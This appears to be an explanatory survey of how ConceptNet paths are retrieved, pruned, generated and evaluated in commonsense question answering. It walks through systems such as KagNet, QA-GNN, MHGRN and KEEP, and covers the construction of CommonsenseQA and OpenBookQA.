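# Knowledge-Graph Paths in Commonsense Question Answering: How They Are Retrieved, Used and Tested

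## Commonsense questions, concept graphs and the case for retrieved paths

Commonsense question answering is the task of answering questions that depend on everyday knowledge the question leaves out. People rarely write this knowledge down because readers already have it, so the text a program learns from may contain less of it than one would expect. One way to supply it is a commonsense graph, a database of everyday concepts joined by labelled links. A system looks up chains of links from the concepts in a question to the concepts in a possible answer. It then gives those chains to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict words, to help it choose an answer. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers mostly built special neural networks to process the chains. With today's large language models, they more often put the chains in the prompt.

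*KagNet* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduces one of the first of these systems with the question "Where do adults use glue sticks?" and the options classroom, office and desk drawer. The right answer is office. Glue sticks can be found in all three places, so knowing where they are is not enough to answer the question. The word "adults" counts against classroom, where mostly children use glue, and "use" counts against desk drawer, where glue sticks are stored.

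### How a language model scores an answer option

The simplest method is to join the question to each option, use a language model to compute the probability of each resulting text, and choose the option whose text is most probable. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) tried this in *CommonsenseQA* with an older language model. Where they could, they first turned the question into a statement, so that "What is usually next to a door?" with the option "wall" became "Wall is usually next to a door".

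Most graph systems build on a second method, fine-tuning, which adds a round of training on the task itself. Talmor and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and trained on text by having it predict missing words. They gave it the question and one option as a single input, with a special marker at the front and a separator between the two. BERT converts this input into vectors (lists of numbers), and the vector at the front marker represents the question and option together. A small extra layer turns that vector into a score for the option. The model scores every other option the same way.

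The softmax formula then converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. With invented scores of 2.0 for office, 1.5 for classroom and 0.5 for desk drawer, the probabilities are about 55%, 33% and 12%. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the right option's probability across thousands of example questions.

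The model scores each option separately. While it processes "office", it has no access to "classroom", and it brings the two together only in the final formula. Lin and colleagues list this as one weakness of their system, since some questions have several highly plausible answers that need to be compared directly.

### ConceptNet

Nearly all work on commonsense paths uses one graph, ConceptNet. It began as a machine-readable version of Open Mind Common Sense, a project that collected everyday facts from volunteers. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes the release that later systems use. That release also includes facts from games that collect common knowledge from players, the dictionary Wiktionary, the lexical database WordNet and its counterparts in other languages, the category hierarchy OpenCyc, and part of DBPedia, which holds facts extracted from Wikipedia's infoboxes.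 Wiktionary contributes 18.1 million of the roughly 21 million links. But many of the links useful for everyday questions, such as the one recording that people use a car for driving, come from the volunteers and the games.

You can see the volunteers' influence in the entries. ConceptNet's *office* entry sensibly places computers, chairs and copy machines in an office, but it also lists "page my crush" as something an office is capable of.

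Each link is labeled with a relation such as AtLocation, UsedFor, CapableOf or Causes. Speer and colleagues count 36 core relations. Seven, including Synonym and Antonym, hold in both directions, and the others run one way. The vaguest is RelatedTo, which ConceptNet's *Relations* page reserves for a positive relationship whose nature is unclear from the data. A concept is a word or short phrase, usually with all its senses lumped together, so "lead" the metal and "lead" the verb share a node. Speer and colleagues accepted this because ambiguous words are easy to extract from ordinary text, which is ambiguous too.

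The full graph has over 8 million nodes, about 1.5 million of them English. Question-answering systems use a smaller English part, which Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *QA-GNN*, put at 799,273 concepts and 2,487,810 links, or about three links per concept. Researchers tend to merge relations to make the graph denser. Lin and colleagues reduced 42 types to 17. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering*, followed them and added a reverse version of each relation, for 34 in all. Merging loses some detail. In Feng and colleagues' version, Synonym becomes RelatedTo and HasPrerequisite becomes HasSubevent, so the graph no longer distinguishes a thing you must do beforehand from a thing that happens along the way.

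A triple is one link with its two ends, for example (glue stick, AtLocation, office). A relational path is a chain of triples, and each link in it is a hop. ConceptNet also holds (office, UsedFor, work), so this is a two-hop path:

glue stick → AtLocation → office → UsedFor → work

Reverse relations also let a path cross a link backwards. If the graph has a CapableOf link from "adult" to "work", then "adult" reaches "office" in two hops, through CapableOf and a reversed UsedFor. This path connects the word that decides the question to the right option. Lin and colleagues draw a simple graph of this kind with adult, work, use, glue stick and office, but warn that the graphs a system actually retrieves are usually much more complicated and noisier.

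One-hop paths from "glue stick" do not settle the question. ConceptNet's *glue stick* entry lists a classroom, an office and a desk drawer among its locations, so all three options are one AtLocation link away. This is because the question writers started from those links.

### CommonsenseQA

The question belongs to a type of test that Talmor and colleagues designed to be easy for people but not solvable by word association alone. They kept ConceptNet triples with 22 relations, leaving out general relations such as RelatedTo and ones already heavily studied, such as IsA. They also removed triples with a concept longer than four words or not in English, and triples whose two concepts had nearly the same spelling, which left 236,208. The first concept in each triple is the question concept and the second is the answer concept.

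Next they grouped triples into sets of three that shared a question concept and a relation but had different answers. "River", for instance, is linked to waterfall, bridge and valley by AtLocation. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw the question concept and the three answers, and wrote three questions. Each question had to contain the question concept, and exactly one of the three answers had to be right. Workers also had instructions to avoid giveaway words, such as "open" where the answer is "door". One worker asked where to stand on a river to see falling water and stay dry, which makes bridge right and waterfall wrong.

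The worker then added two more wrong options: one picked from ConceptNet, with the same relation to the question concept, and one that the worker made up. So the five options of a finished question come from different places:

- the right answer, from ConceptNet
- two wrong answers from the same group of three
- a third wrong answer, also a ConceptNet neighbour of the question concept by the same relation
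- a fourth wrong answer that a person wrote freely.

Two other workers answered each question, and Talmor and colleagues discarded it if both got it wrong, which removed 15% of the questions. The first count included 12,247 of 16,242 questions, and version 1.11, the release that researchers use, has 12,102. On a sample of 100 questions, the majority vote of five people was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

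Nearly half the questions (47.3%) came from AtLocation triples and another 17.3% from Causes triples. But the workers saw only the concepts, not the relation, and they often asked about something else. "What do audiences clap for?" came from an AtLocation triple, though the answer depends on social convention. So the triple a question came from does not always contain the knowledge needed to answer it.

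The construction could also let a system with access to ConceptNet rule out a wrong option without understanding the question. Four of the five options are neighbours of the question concept in the graph, and the human-written one need not be. Dropping the odd one out would raise the chance of guessing right from 20% to 25%. Tel-Aviv University's *CommonsenseQA LeaderBoard* page gives this warning about models that use ConceptNet. According to the dataset's main page, Tel-Aviv University's *Question Answering Challenge Targeting Commonsense Knowledge*, the leaderboard no longer accepts submissions that use the graph.

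Even before that rule, testing was slow. The official division has 9,741 questions for training, 1,221 for development (the set on which researchers tune their settings) and 1,140 for the final test. The organisers keep the test answers hidden and evaluate submissions once every two weeks, which is too slow for comparing a dozen variants of a system. Lin and colleagues therefore took 1,241 random questions from the training set as their own test set, leaving 8,500 to train on. Later systems adopted this division, known as the in-house split. On its test set, one percentage point is about twelve questions. In-house and official test scores aren't directly comparable, because they come from different questions and from models with different amounts of training data.

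### OpenBookQA

CommonsenseQA was built from ConceptNet, so success on it might reflect that shared origin. Most of the graph systems also report results on OpenBookQA, which was not built from ConceptNet. Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, modelled this dataset on open-book exams. The "book" is a set of 1,326 elementary science facts. The dataset has 5,957 four-option questions, with 4,957 for training, 500 for development and 500 for testing.

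A worker saw one fact from the book, thought of a second, commonly known fact to combine with it, and turned the combination into a question with three wrong options. One such question is "Which of these would let the most heat travel through?", and the right option is a steel spoon in a cafeteria. The book states that metal conducts heat, but the reader has to know that steel is a metal. The worker then tested the question on two simple programs, one based on text search and one on word association, and rewrote it if either answered correctly. A question was kept only if at least four of five new workers then got it right. This test removed 2,183 of 8,140 questions. Mihaylov and colleagues put human accuracy close to 92%.

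The OpenBookQA paper names ConceptNet as one possible source for the missing second fact, but nobody used it to write the questions or the options. The right answer need not be a concept in the graph ("a steel spoon in a cafeteria" is an unlikely node), and no option stands out as the only one written by a person. In a manual check of 100 training questions, most of the extra facts were simple ones about what an object is made of or what kind of thing it is. ConceptNet has relations for both, MadeOf and IsA.

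### Scoring an option with text and graph together

A system that uses the graph keeps the language model's way of scoring and adds a second input. Feng and colleagues set out the scheme plainly, and it fits most of the systems from 2019 to 2022 with small changes. For a question *q* and one option *a*:

1. The language model encodes the text of the question and option as a vector *s*.
2. The system retrieves a subgraph, the small part of ConceptNet that connects the concepts in *q* with those in *a*. A graph encoder turns it into a vector *g*.
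3. A small neural network takes *s* and *g* end to end and produces one number, score(*q*, *a*).
4. After doing this for every option, the system picks the option with the highest score.

For the glue-stick question this means three subgraphs, one each for classroom, office and desk drawer, and three graph vectors. Training uses the softmax formula again and minimises

−log [ exp(score(*q*, *a*\*)) / Σ exp(score(*q*, *a*)) ]

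where *a*\* is the right option and the sum runs over all of them. The quantity shrinks as the right option pulls ahead. In Feng and colleagues' system the training adjusts the text encoder and the graph encoder at the same time. Lin and colleagues work differently: they mix the text vector into the graph vector before scoring.

Removing *g* leaves the matched baseline, which is the same language model trained and tested in the same way without the graph. The usual evidence that the graph helps is the difference in accuracy between the models with and without it.

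### The case for paths, as five premises

Lin and colleagues argue for graphs partly on grounds of trust. A fine-tuned language model doesn't show clearly how it reached an answer, whereas a graph's knowledge is explicit and people can extend it. Feng and colleagues make the same point with a path from "child" by AtLocation to "classroom" and then by Synonym to "schoolroom", which they present as natural evidence for the answer "schoolroom". Stanford AI Lab's *Question Answering with Knowledge*, a plain-language account of QA-GNN, adds that graphs contain obvious facts that people do not often write down, such as that people breathe.

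Taken together, these arguments amount to a claim that retrieved paths support reasoning. For that to be true, five things have to hold.

1. *The graph holds a fact the question turns on.* One would expect this of CommonsenseQA at least, since its authors took every right answer from a ConceptNet triple that starts at a concept in the question.
2. *Retrieval returns that fact.* The question has to mention its own question concept, and a computer can list the short paths from there to an option far more thoroughly than a person could.
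3. *The model reads its content, so that the score depends on which concepts and relations the path contains.* Training rewards whatever separates right options from wrong ones, and if relations such as UsedFor and AtLocation do that, the graph encoder should learn to tell them apart.
4. *Answers improve over the same model alone, because of that content.* Several research groups report higher accuracy with the graph than without it, and a model trained on text could easily lack facts that people seldom write down.
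5. *The path shown to the user is the reason for the answer.* Systems such as KagNet pick the path to display by the weight it received inside the very computation that produced the score.

Some of these premises can be true while others are false. A gap in accuracy is not enough to establish the fourth, because a system that used ConceptNet only to discard the human-written option would beat its matched baseline without using any relations. The fifth depends on the third, because if the score would have been the same whatever the path contained, the path cannot be why the model chose "office", however sensible it looks.

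## Finding paths between a question and its answer options

A system has to find useful paths in a graph with about 2.5 million links. Even a simple search will find the link that a CommonsenseQA question came from, but most of the wrong options are also one link away from the question's main concept, so the glue-stick question needs the longer path from "adult" to "office". Retrieval is only useful if it finds paths like that one without also returning hundreds of others.

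Most graph systems from 2019 to 2022 used KagNet's retrieval method, sometimes with changes. KagNet matches words to concepts, searches for paths between the matched concepts, and throws out weak paths.

### Matching words to concepts

The simplest way to match concepts is to take every run of consecutive words in the text and look for a concept with exactly that name. This can return irrelevant or ambiguous concepts, as Lin and colleagues show with the question "Sitting too close to watch tv can cause what sort of pain?" Exact matching returns *sitting*, *close*, *watch tv*, *watch*, *tv*, *sort* and *pain*, among others. "Sort" is unrelated to the question's subject. "Close" is relevant, but its node also covers the verb, so a search from it can reach concepts related to doors.

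KagNet adds two rules. Lemmatisation reduces words to their dictionary forms, so that "adults" matches *adult* and "glue sticks" matches *glue stick*. Stop-word filtering drops common words such as "where" and "do". Neither rule targets "sort" or "close", which are ordinary content words in other sentences. Lin and colleagues leave such errors to the later stages, and describe retrieving knowledge that fits the context as an open research question.

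For the glue-stick question, these rules leave *adult*, *use* and *glue stick*. They probably also leave *glue* and *stick*, since the matcher also matches shorter phrases inside longer ones (it returned *watch* and *tv* as well as *watch tv*). The option "office" gives one concept, while "desk drawer" can give three: *desk drawer*, *desk* and *drawer*.

Matching by words also loses negation. Yasunaga and colleagues discuss a question that asks what a round brush is an example of "if it is not used for hair". The right answer is art supply. Deleting "not" changes the answer to hair brush, but the system still matches the same concepts and retrieves the same information. Lin and colleagues list negation among KagNet's failures for this reason, and say it can lead the system to choose the opposite of the right answer.

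They also report that over 98% of question-option pairs have more than one matched concept, which they take as a sign of very high recall. This is a weak test, because the television question would pass it even if the only matches were "sort" and "close".

OpenBookQA's answer options are harder to match than CommonsenseQA's because they are often phrases. "A steel spoon in a cafeteria" would be split into pieces such as *steel*, *spoon* and *cafeteria*. A path from *steel* through *metal* to *heat* would supply the fact needed to answer the question. The paths from *cafeteria* would be about food and schools, but the matching step doesn't mark them as less important.

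Later tools are more selective. *CO-NNECT* (2021) uses CoCo-Ex, a program that extracts only the meaningful concepts from a text and maps them to ConceptNet nodes, allowing for different forms of a concept's name.

### Searching for paths

Ideally, a system would retrieve the smallest part of the graph that connects all the matched concepts. Finding it is known as the Steiner tree problem, which is NP-complete, so in practice exact methods become too slow on large graphs. Lin and colleagues judged this search impractical for ConceptNet because the graph is both huge and incomplete.

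KagNet instead pairs every question concept with every option concept and lists the paths of up to three hops between them. It then adds any direct links between two question concepts or between two option concepts. It searches the version of ConceptNet whose 42 relations are merged into 17.

The option "office" has five pairs to search, one for each concept in the question. The search could find the one-hop path from *glue stick* to *office* and the two-hop path from *adult* through *work* to *office*.

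The search for "classroom" returns the matching one-hop path, glue stick → AtLocation → classroom. If the graph has the links, it might also return a path from *adult* through *teach* to *classroom*, which would look as good as the one through *work*. The search only shows that a connection exists, and in a graph of common words almost any two concepts are connected within three hops.

### How the number of paths grows

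Feng and colleagues measured the number of paths in subgraphs retrieved for CommonsenseQA and found that it grows polynomially with the number of concepts and exponentially with the number of hops.

It's easy to see why. A path of *K* hops visits *K* + 1 concepts and crosses *K* links. Suppose a subgraph has *n* concepts and *m* relation types, and every relation could hold between every two concepts. Then there are up to

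*n*^(*K*+1) × *m*^*K*

paths. For three-hop paths this is *n*⁴ × *m*³, so doubling the number of concepts multiplies the number of paths by 16. Each extra hop multiplies it by *n* × *m*.

Real subgraphs are much sparser than this, but the number of walks still grows exponentially with the number of hops. If each concept has *d* links, there are about *d*^*K* *K*-hop walks from a starting point. The English part of ConceptNet has about three links per concept, and each link joins two concepts, so the average *d* is about 6. This gives roughly 6 one-hop walks, 39 two-hop walks and 240 three-hop walks from a single concept. The everyday words that appear in questions tend to have far more links than average, so the true numbers are higher.

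Yasunaga and colleagues found that three-hop retrieval from ConceptNet returns over 400 concepts on average for one question and one answer option. Their illustration includes retrieved concepts that are off-topic (*holiday*, *river bank*) or too general to help (*human*, *place*).

One response is to search only short paths. Feng and colleagues keep every concept on a two-hop path between any two matched concepts, along with all the links among the concepts they keep, and do no pruning. When they varied how many hops their graph encoder, MHGRN, could follow within this subgraph, accuracy began to drop beyond three. They suggest this is because noise grows exponentially as paths get longer.

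### Pruning paths with a graph embedding

KagNet keeps the three-hop search and prunes the results. To do this it uses a graph embedding, which assigns a vector to every concept and every relation. Lin and colleagues trained theirs with a method called TransE, which treats a relation as a step from one concept to another. Training adjusts the vectors so that, for a triple in the graph such as (glue stick, AtLocation, office),

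vector(glue stick) + vector(AtLocation) ≈ vector(office).

A triple scores higher when its two sides are closer. KagNet multiplies the scores of a path's triples to get the path's score, and drops paths that score below 0.15.

With made-up scores of 0.6 and 0.5 for its two links, the path from *adult* through *work* to *office* would score 0.30 and pass the 0.15 threshold. A three-hop path with 0.5 on every link would score 0.125 and fail. If triple scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold is stricter for longer paths. A one-hop path needs a score of only 0.15, but if all links score equally, each needs about 0.39 in a two-hop path and about 0.53 in a three-hop path.

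This pruning kept 67.21% of the paths. Lin and colleagues did not prune concept pairs with fewer than three paths. Pruning raised KagNet's accuracy on the in-house test questions from 55.27% to 57.16%. The underlying language model, BERT-large, scored 55.84% when fine-tuned without any graph, so KagNet without pruning did slightly worse than the language model alone. The pattern was the same on the development questions.

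The embedding is limited because its scores don't depend on the question. It measures how well a triple fits the rest of ConceptNet, so a path that starts from *sort* gets the same score in a question about sore eyes as in one about sorting laundry.

### Scoring concepts against the question

QA-GNN's relevance score is meant to fix this. Yasunaga and colleagues take the text of the question and option together, *z*, add the name of a retrieved concept, *v*, and use a language model to compute

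ρ(*v*) = *f*_head( *f*_enc( [text(*z*); text(*v*)] ) ).

Here *f*_enc is the part of the language model that turns text into vectors, and *f*_head is the part that turns those vectors into the probability the model assigns to the concept's name, given the question and option. For example, *work* should score higher than *river bank* after the text "Where do adults use glue sticks? office".

Like MHGRN, QA-GNN retrieves concepts on paths of up to two hops. It keeps the 200 with the highest scores and passes their scores to the graph encoder as an extra feature that affects how much weight each concept gets.

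Adding the score raised accuracy on the in-house development questions from 75.56% to 76.54%, a gain of about 12 questions out of 1,221. Yasunaga and colleagues also tried giving the encoder a vector for each concept, computed from the same combined text, instead of the score. This reached 76.31%, and using both reached 76.52%, so the score alone seems to capture most of the useful information.

The gain should be largest where retrieval is noisiest. To check this, Yasunaga and colleagues split the in-house test questions by the number of matched concepts. Subgraphs averaged about 90 concepts for questions with up to ten matched concepts and about 160 for questions with more than ten. All the systems below use RoBERTa-large, a 2019 successor to BERT.

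| System | Accuracy, up to 10 matched concepts | Accuracy, more than 10 |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, no graph | 68.4% | 70.0% |
| MHGRN | 71.5% | 70.1% |
| QA-GNN without relevance scores | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| QA-GNN | 73.4% | 73.5% |

MHGRN beats the language model by 3.1 points on questions with few concepts but by 0.1 points on questions with many, where the graph adds almost nothing. Relevance scores add 0.6 points to QA-GNN on questions with few concepts and 2.0 points on questions with many, as expected. But judging from the overall accuracies, between a fifth and a little over a quarter of the 1,241 test questions have many concepts, so the 2.0-point gain is only about five to seven questions.

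I think there are two reasons not to lean too hard on this kind of score, whatever its effect on accuracy.

The score depends on the option as well as the question, so concepts that suit "classroom" will score higher when that is the option, and likewise for "office". It filters out irrelevant concepts for wrong options as well as right ones. The score also comes from the language model, whose gaps the graph is supposed to fill. If the model doesn't associate a concept with the question, that concept gets a low score, even when it would have supplied the missing fact.

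### Which paths look sensible to people

Zhou, Schockaert and Shah (2019), in *Predicting ConceptNet Path Quality Using Crowdsourced Assessments of Naturalness*, tested path selection more directly. They showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk two ConceptNet paths at a time and asked which was more natural, deliberately without defining the word. About 1,500 valid questionnaires gave them around 90,000 comparisons. They then trained a small neural network to give each path a naturalness score *m*, so that the probability of a person preferring path 1 to path 2 is

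*e*^*m*₁ / (*e*^*m*₁ + *e*^*m*₂).

People often disagree about such pairs. On 59 pairs that 16 people each judged, a perfect predictor of the majority view would agree with individual answers only 70.1% of the time. The network reached 67.9% on paths among common English words. Zhou and colleagues compared it with four rules of thumb for choosing paths, where a coin toss would get 50%:

- prefer paths whose linked concepts have similar word vectors: 57.5%
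- prefer shorter paths: 55.8%
- prefer paths whose two ends have similar word vectors: 52.3%
- prefer paths with fewer branches leading off them: 46.8%

The best of these rules often fails because very common words have vectors close to those of many other words. It ranks the path from *bee* through *a* and *after* to *attack* in the top 10%. Between *lead* and *poison*, it picks a path through *take* and *give*, which uses "lead" as a verb. For the same pair, the trained network picks a path through *toxic* and *lethal*.

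Zhou and colleagues also used the selected paths in two practical tasks, adding words from the paths to 44 difficult search queries and solving word analogies. Some of the rules did no better in these tasks than choosing paths at random. The analogy result is weak evidence by itself because it rests on only 11 questions.

They did not test TransE pruning or question answering, and a natural path is not necessarily useful. For example, glue stick → AtLocation → classroom is a very natural path, but it supports the wrong answer.

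### Searching without answer options

All the searches so far have a target, because the answer options are known in advance. Ling, Zhang and colleagues (2023) removed the options in *Open-ended Commonsense Reasoning with Unrestricted Answer Scope*. Their system, KEEP, starts from the question's concepts and has to find an answer somewhere in ConceptNet. They note that expanding everything is impractical, because a three-hop neighbourhood around three concepts can easily reach 1,000 nodes.

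KEEP therefore uses a language model to guide the search one hop at a time. The paper's example question is "What do people aim to do at work?"

1. KEEP matches the question to *people*, *work* and *aim*.
2. It looks at each concept's neighbours and turns each link into a sentence. The link from *work* to *office* becomes "work is related to office".
3. It joins the question, the new concept and the sentence, giving the question followed by "office, because work is related to office".
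4. The language model scores this text. KEEP hides one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, takes the log of the probability that the model gives to the hidden token, and averages over all *N* tokens:

   φ = (1/*N*) Σ log *p*(token *n* | the other tokens)

5. KEEP keeps only the highest-scoring paths, a method known as beam search, and expands them by another hop, up to three.
6. It adds up the scores along each path. The concept at the end of the best path is the answer, and the path doubles as the explanation.

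In the example, one path goes from *work* through *office* to *finish jobs*.

Human annotators judged the answers because there is no answer key without a list of options. On 1,140 CommonsenseQA questions, KEEP's top answer was right 52.3% of the time, compared with 27.5% for RoBERTa-large without the graph and 47.6% for GPT-3, a much larger model. But KEEP got only 38.5% before Ling and colleagues fine-tuned its language model on sentences made from ConceptNet paths. Those paths ran from the concepts in training questions to their correct answers, and GPT-3 had no such training. The comparison shows that the whole method, including the fine-tuning, works, but it gives less evidence about the search alone.

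Adding a second hop raised accuracy from 37.9% to 51.5%, and adding a third raised it only to 52.3%. This fits the choice by Feng and colleagues and by Yasunaga and colleagues to stop at two hops.

The search still makes errors that any ConceptNet user would recognise. One question asked where a weasel kept stealing eggs from, and KEEP's five answers included "hen house" and "farm", but also "roomful of junkies". Annotators checked the paths behind 910 correct answers and accepted 809 as valid. One rejected path, for a question about where a business restaurant is likely to be, started from *business* and ignored the restaurant.

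### Retrievers from 2025 and 2026

Newer retrievers use language models for more of the search. Most are designed for general knowledge graphs such as Wikidata rather than for ConceptNet, so their results do not carry over directly to commonsense questions.

Some methods rank whole paths. In *RJE* (2025), a small language model takes the question and a complete path as one input, scores the pair for relevance, and passes only the top few paths to a larger model. Unlike QA-GNN's score, this one covers the relations as well as the concepts. The training labels mark a path as good if it contains a correct answer. With multiple-choice questions, a ranker trained this way would be learning to answer the question itself, so it would be hard to tell how much the path contributed.

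Other methods let the model choose each step. In *Beyond Explicit Edges* (2026), a large language model receives the path so far and a numbered list of neighbouring triples. It picks the most promising ones and decides whether it has enough information to stop. This search is similar to KEEP's, but uses an explicit choice instead of a probability score. It needs a model call at every step, and *PathMind* was designed partly because frequent calls use a lot of resources.

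A language model can also propose paths before the graph is searched. *BYOKG-RAG* (2025) has a language model write chains of relations, and a program then follows them through the graph and returns the ones that exist. The model also guesses some answers, and the program finds the shortest paths to them from the concepts in the question. With multiple-choice questions, the options could replace the guesses, making this second search much like KagNet's.

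*Knowledge Graph-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Schema Matching* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes Wikidata paths from memory. This works because the model has learned much of Wikidata's contents, but it sometimes produces identifiers that do not exist there, so checking the paths against the graph matters.

There is also some evidence that careful selection matters less to large language models than earlier work suggests. *Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports that adding three seemingly irrelevant sentences, drawn from random walks through a knowledge graph, to commonsense questions improved the model's performance. If this result holds up, a gain in accuracy is poor evidence that a retriever found the right fact.

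Other researchers retrieve text instead of paths. A retrieved document may not contain the commonsense fact a question needs, so *Connecting the Knowledge Dots* (2025) introduces ReConnect, a system that combines knowledge from several loosely related documents into one direct explanation. Its average accuracy was 2.0% higher than that of the best earlier methods on benchmarks like those it was developed for, and 4.6% higher on unfamiliar ones.

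## When the graph lacks the needed path

A search can return only links that ConceptNet contains. A graph's coverage is the share of questions for which it has what the system needs. A graph weakly covers a question if any path joins the question's concepts to the right answer, and strongly covers it if one of those paths states the fact that decides the question. The direct link from *glue stick* to *office* gives weak coverage of the glue-stick question, but strong coverage also requires a connection between adults and work.

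### Three kinds of gap

Sometimes the graph lacks the needed fact. *Connecting the Dots* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2020) gives the question "In what geological feature will you find fungus growing?", where the correct option is cave. The graph is missing the IsA link from *cave* to *geological feature*, which would settle the question. A link from fungus to damp places would not, because it fits the options basement and shower stall just as well.

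In other cases the graph has the fact in different words. One question in *ProtoQA* (2020), a dataset of questions with several acceptable answers, asks for something other than music that you might hear on a morning radio show, and one answer is "weather report". ConceptNet records this as a link from *listen to radio* to *you hear local weather report*. A matcher that looks for concepts named exactly as in the text will miss both.

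The graph can also have a connection that is too vague to help. *CO-NNECT* includes an argument in which someone wants to delete a Facebook account because a company profits from their data. The missing fact is that a Facebook account makes your data available. The ConceptNet path goes from *facebook* to *book* to *data*, and both links are RelatedTo.

A system that treats finding any path as success will miss this last problem. Better matching can fix a difference in names, but a fact missing from the graph has to come from another source.

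### How often ConceptNet connects a question to its answer

ConceptNet's coverage of CommonsenseQA is very high if any connecting path counts. *Coarse-to-Careful* (2021) reports an average of one direct link, 32 paths of up to two hops, and 321 of up to three hops per question-option pair, after filtering out weak paths. These are averages over both right and wrong options, so they do not give the share of questions with no path.

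*CommonsenseVIS* (2023), which describes a tool for inspecting what language models have learned, reports that ConceptNet contains most of the knowledge that CommonsenseQA questions need. It also notes that the graph mainly covers categories, word meanings and physical facts, and is weaker on time and on what people can infer from events. Differences in naming between the questions and the graph seem to be a minor problem in this dataset. *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* (2020) describes a filter that removed only 74 questions for not mentioning their question concept in ConceptNet's form, while the development set alone has 1,221 questions.

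High coverage is partly a result of writing the questions from ConceptNet links. But the original link alone is often not enough to answer the question. When Talmor and colleagues annotated 100 questions with the kinds of commonsense a person would use to answer them, they found an average of 1.75 kinds per question.

Coverage looks much worse on questions that were not written from ConceptNet. *ProtoQA* checked whether a keyword in the question had a direct ConceptNet link to a keyword in the answer, and found one for 24.3% of the answer groups in the development set. This figure is too low in that it ignores longer paths, but too high in that it counts links irrelevant to the question. For comparison, the top 20 answers from a fine-tuned GPT-2 matched 30.3% of the groups.

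For OpenBookQA, the evidence is accuracy rather than path counts. *Commonsense Knowledge in Word Associations and ConceptNet* (Liu, Cohn and Frermann, 2021) compares ConceptNet with SWOW, a graph built from an experiment in which over 90,000 people saw a word such as "camping" and gave the first words that came to mind, such as "hike" or "trail". SWOW has about an eighth as many concepts as the English part of ConceptNet, but 12.8 links per concept instead of 2.8. ConceptNet contains only 15% of SWOW's links, partly because many of the links it takes from Wiktionary are about word forms rather than everyday life.

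They then gave paths from each graph to the same question-answering system, built on the language model ALBERT. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 63.5% with no graph, 64.7% with ConceptNet and 66.4% with SWOW. On CommonsenseQA, it was 73.8% with no graph, 75.6% with ConceptNet and 74.4% with SWOW. Neither difference between the two graphs was statistically significant. SWOW's links have no relation labels except direction, and merging ConceptNet's 17 relation types into seven, or even one, raised accuracy. So vague links may hurt accuracy little, though they give readers a poor explanation.

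### Writing the missing path

Wang and colleagues handled missing facts by building a path generator from a small version of GPT-2. This language model writes a path between any two concepts, even when the graph has none.

1. They collected example paths from ConceptNet by random walk: start at a concept, move to a random neighbour, and stop after one to three hops. Walks could cross links backwards.
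2. They excluded seven relations that they considered uninformative, including RelatedTo, Synonym and Antonym, and did not allow any relation to appear twice in a path.
3. They took 2.8 million "global" walks that could start anywhere in the graph. They also took a smaller "local" set, 133,612 for CommonsenseQA and 105,155 for OpenBookQA, that started from concepts in each dataset's training questions and options.
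4. They wrote each path as a line of text, with its last concept copied to the front. A path from *magazine* to *bookstore* becomes "bookstore", a separator, and then "magazine IsA book AtLocation bookstore".
5. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to predict the rest of the line from the last concept and the first one.

For a new question, the generator takes one concept from the question and one from an option, and writes the most probable path between them token by token. The destination comes first, so the model has it as input while writing the steps in between. The question-answering system then uses the average of GPT-2's internal vectors over the path, without training the generator further.

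Wang and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa-large reading the question. The CommonsenseQA results are for the in-house test questions.

| Added to RoBERTa-large | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.69% | 64.80% |
| Retrieved paths | 69.59% | 65.20% |
| A single predicted link per concept pair | 69.33% | 66.30% |
| Paths from a generator without GPT-2's pretraining | 68.75% | 65.50% |
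| Generated paths (global walks) | 71.55% | 68.40% |
| Generated and retrieved paths | 72.68% | 71.20% |

Adding both generated and retrieved paths to the language model improved its score by 4.0 points on CommonsenseQA and 6.4 on OpenBookQA. Adding only retrieved paths improved it by less than a point on each.

The advantage of generated paths depended on the language model. With the older BERT-large, generated paths scored 57.21% on CommonsenseQA, retrieved paths 58.92%, and both together 59.07%. With RoBERTa-large, the scores for retrieved paths had a standard deviation of 3.8 points between runs, which makes the 3.1-point gap in the table less certain.

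The generator connected 97% of the concept pairs in CommonsenseQA. About 76% of those paths were novel, meaning they had at least one triple that ConceptNet lacks. On OpenBookQA, 79% of the paths were novel.

Three people rated 50 paths per dataset from 1 to 5 for validity and for relevance to the question. Wang and colleagues report the average ratings as percentages of the maximum, not as shares of valid paths, so the lowest possible score is 20%. Validity averaged 89.2% on CommonsenseQA, or about 4.5 out of 5, and 84.9% on OpenBookQA. Paths from the generator without pretraining averaged 60.1% and 53.7%. One of these paths connected harmony to making peace through *committing perjury*.

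Some of the better paths are still doubtful. The example path from *magazine* to *bookstore* relies on the claim that a magazine is a book. The raters also judged paths to various answer options, so a valid path could lead to a wrong answer.

### Filling in and reweighting links

A generator that links nearly every pair of concepts also produces useless links. *Learning Contextualized Knowledge Structures for Commonsense Reasoning* (Yan, Raman and colleagues, 2020) presents a hybrid graph network designed to add missing links and then reduce the weight of irrelevant ones.

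The network links every concept in the question to every concept in an answer option. If ConceptNet has the link, the network uses a vector for its relation. If not, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on ConceptNet triples generates a relation for the pair, and the network takes the link's vector from that model's internal vectors.

Each link then gets a score that depends on the text of the question and option. A softmax converts the scores into weights *A* that add up to one over all links in the graph, so the weights of all the links around an irrelevant concept, such as *sort* in the television question, can fall close to zero. In many other graph networks, the weights add up to one around each concept, so even the links around an irrelevant concept have a total weight of one.

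Training also adds a penalty, −Σ *A* log *A*, that grows as the weight is spread more evenly, which encourages the network to rely on a few links. The penalty is 1.39 when four links have a weight of 0.25 each, but 0.17 when one link has 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each.

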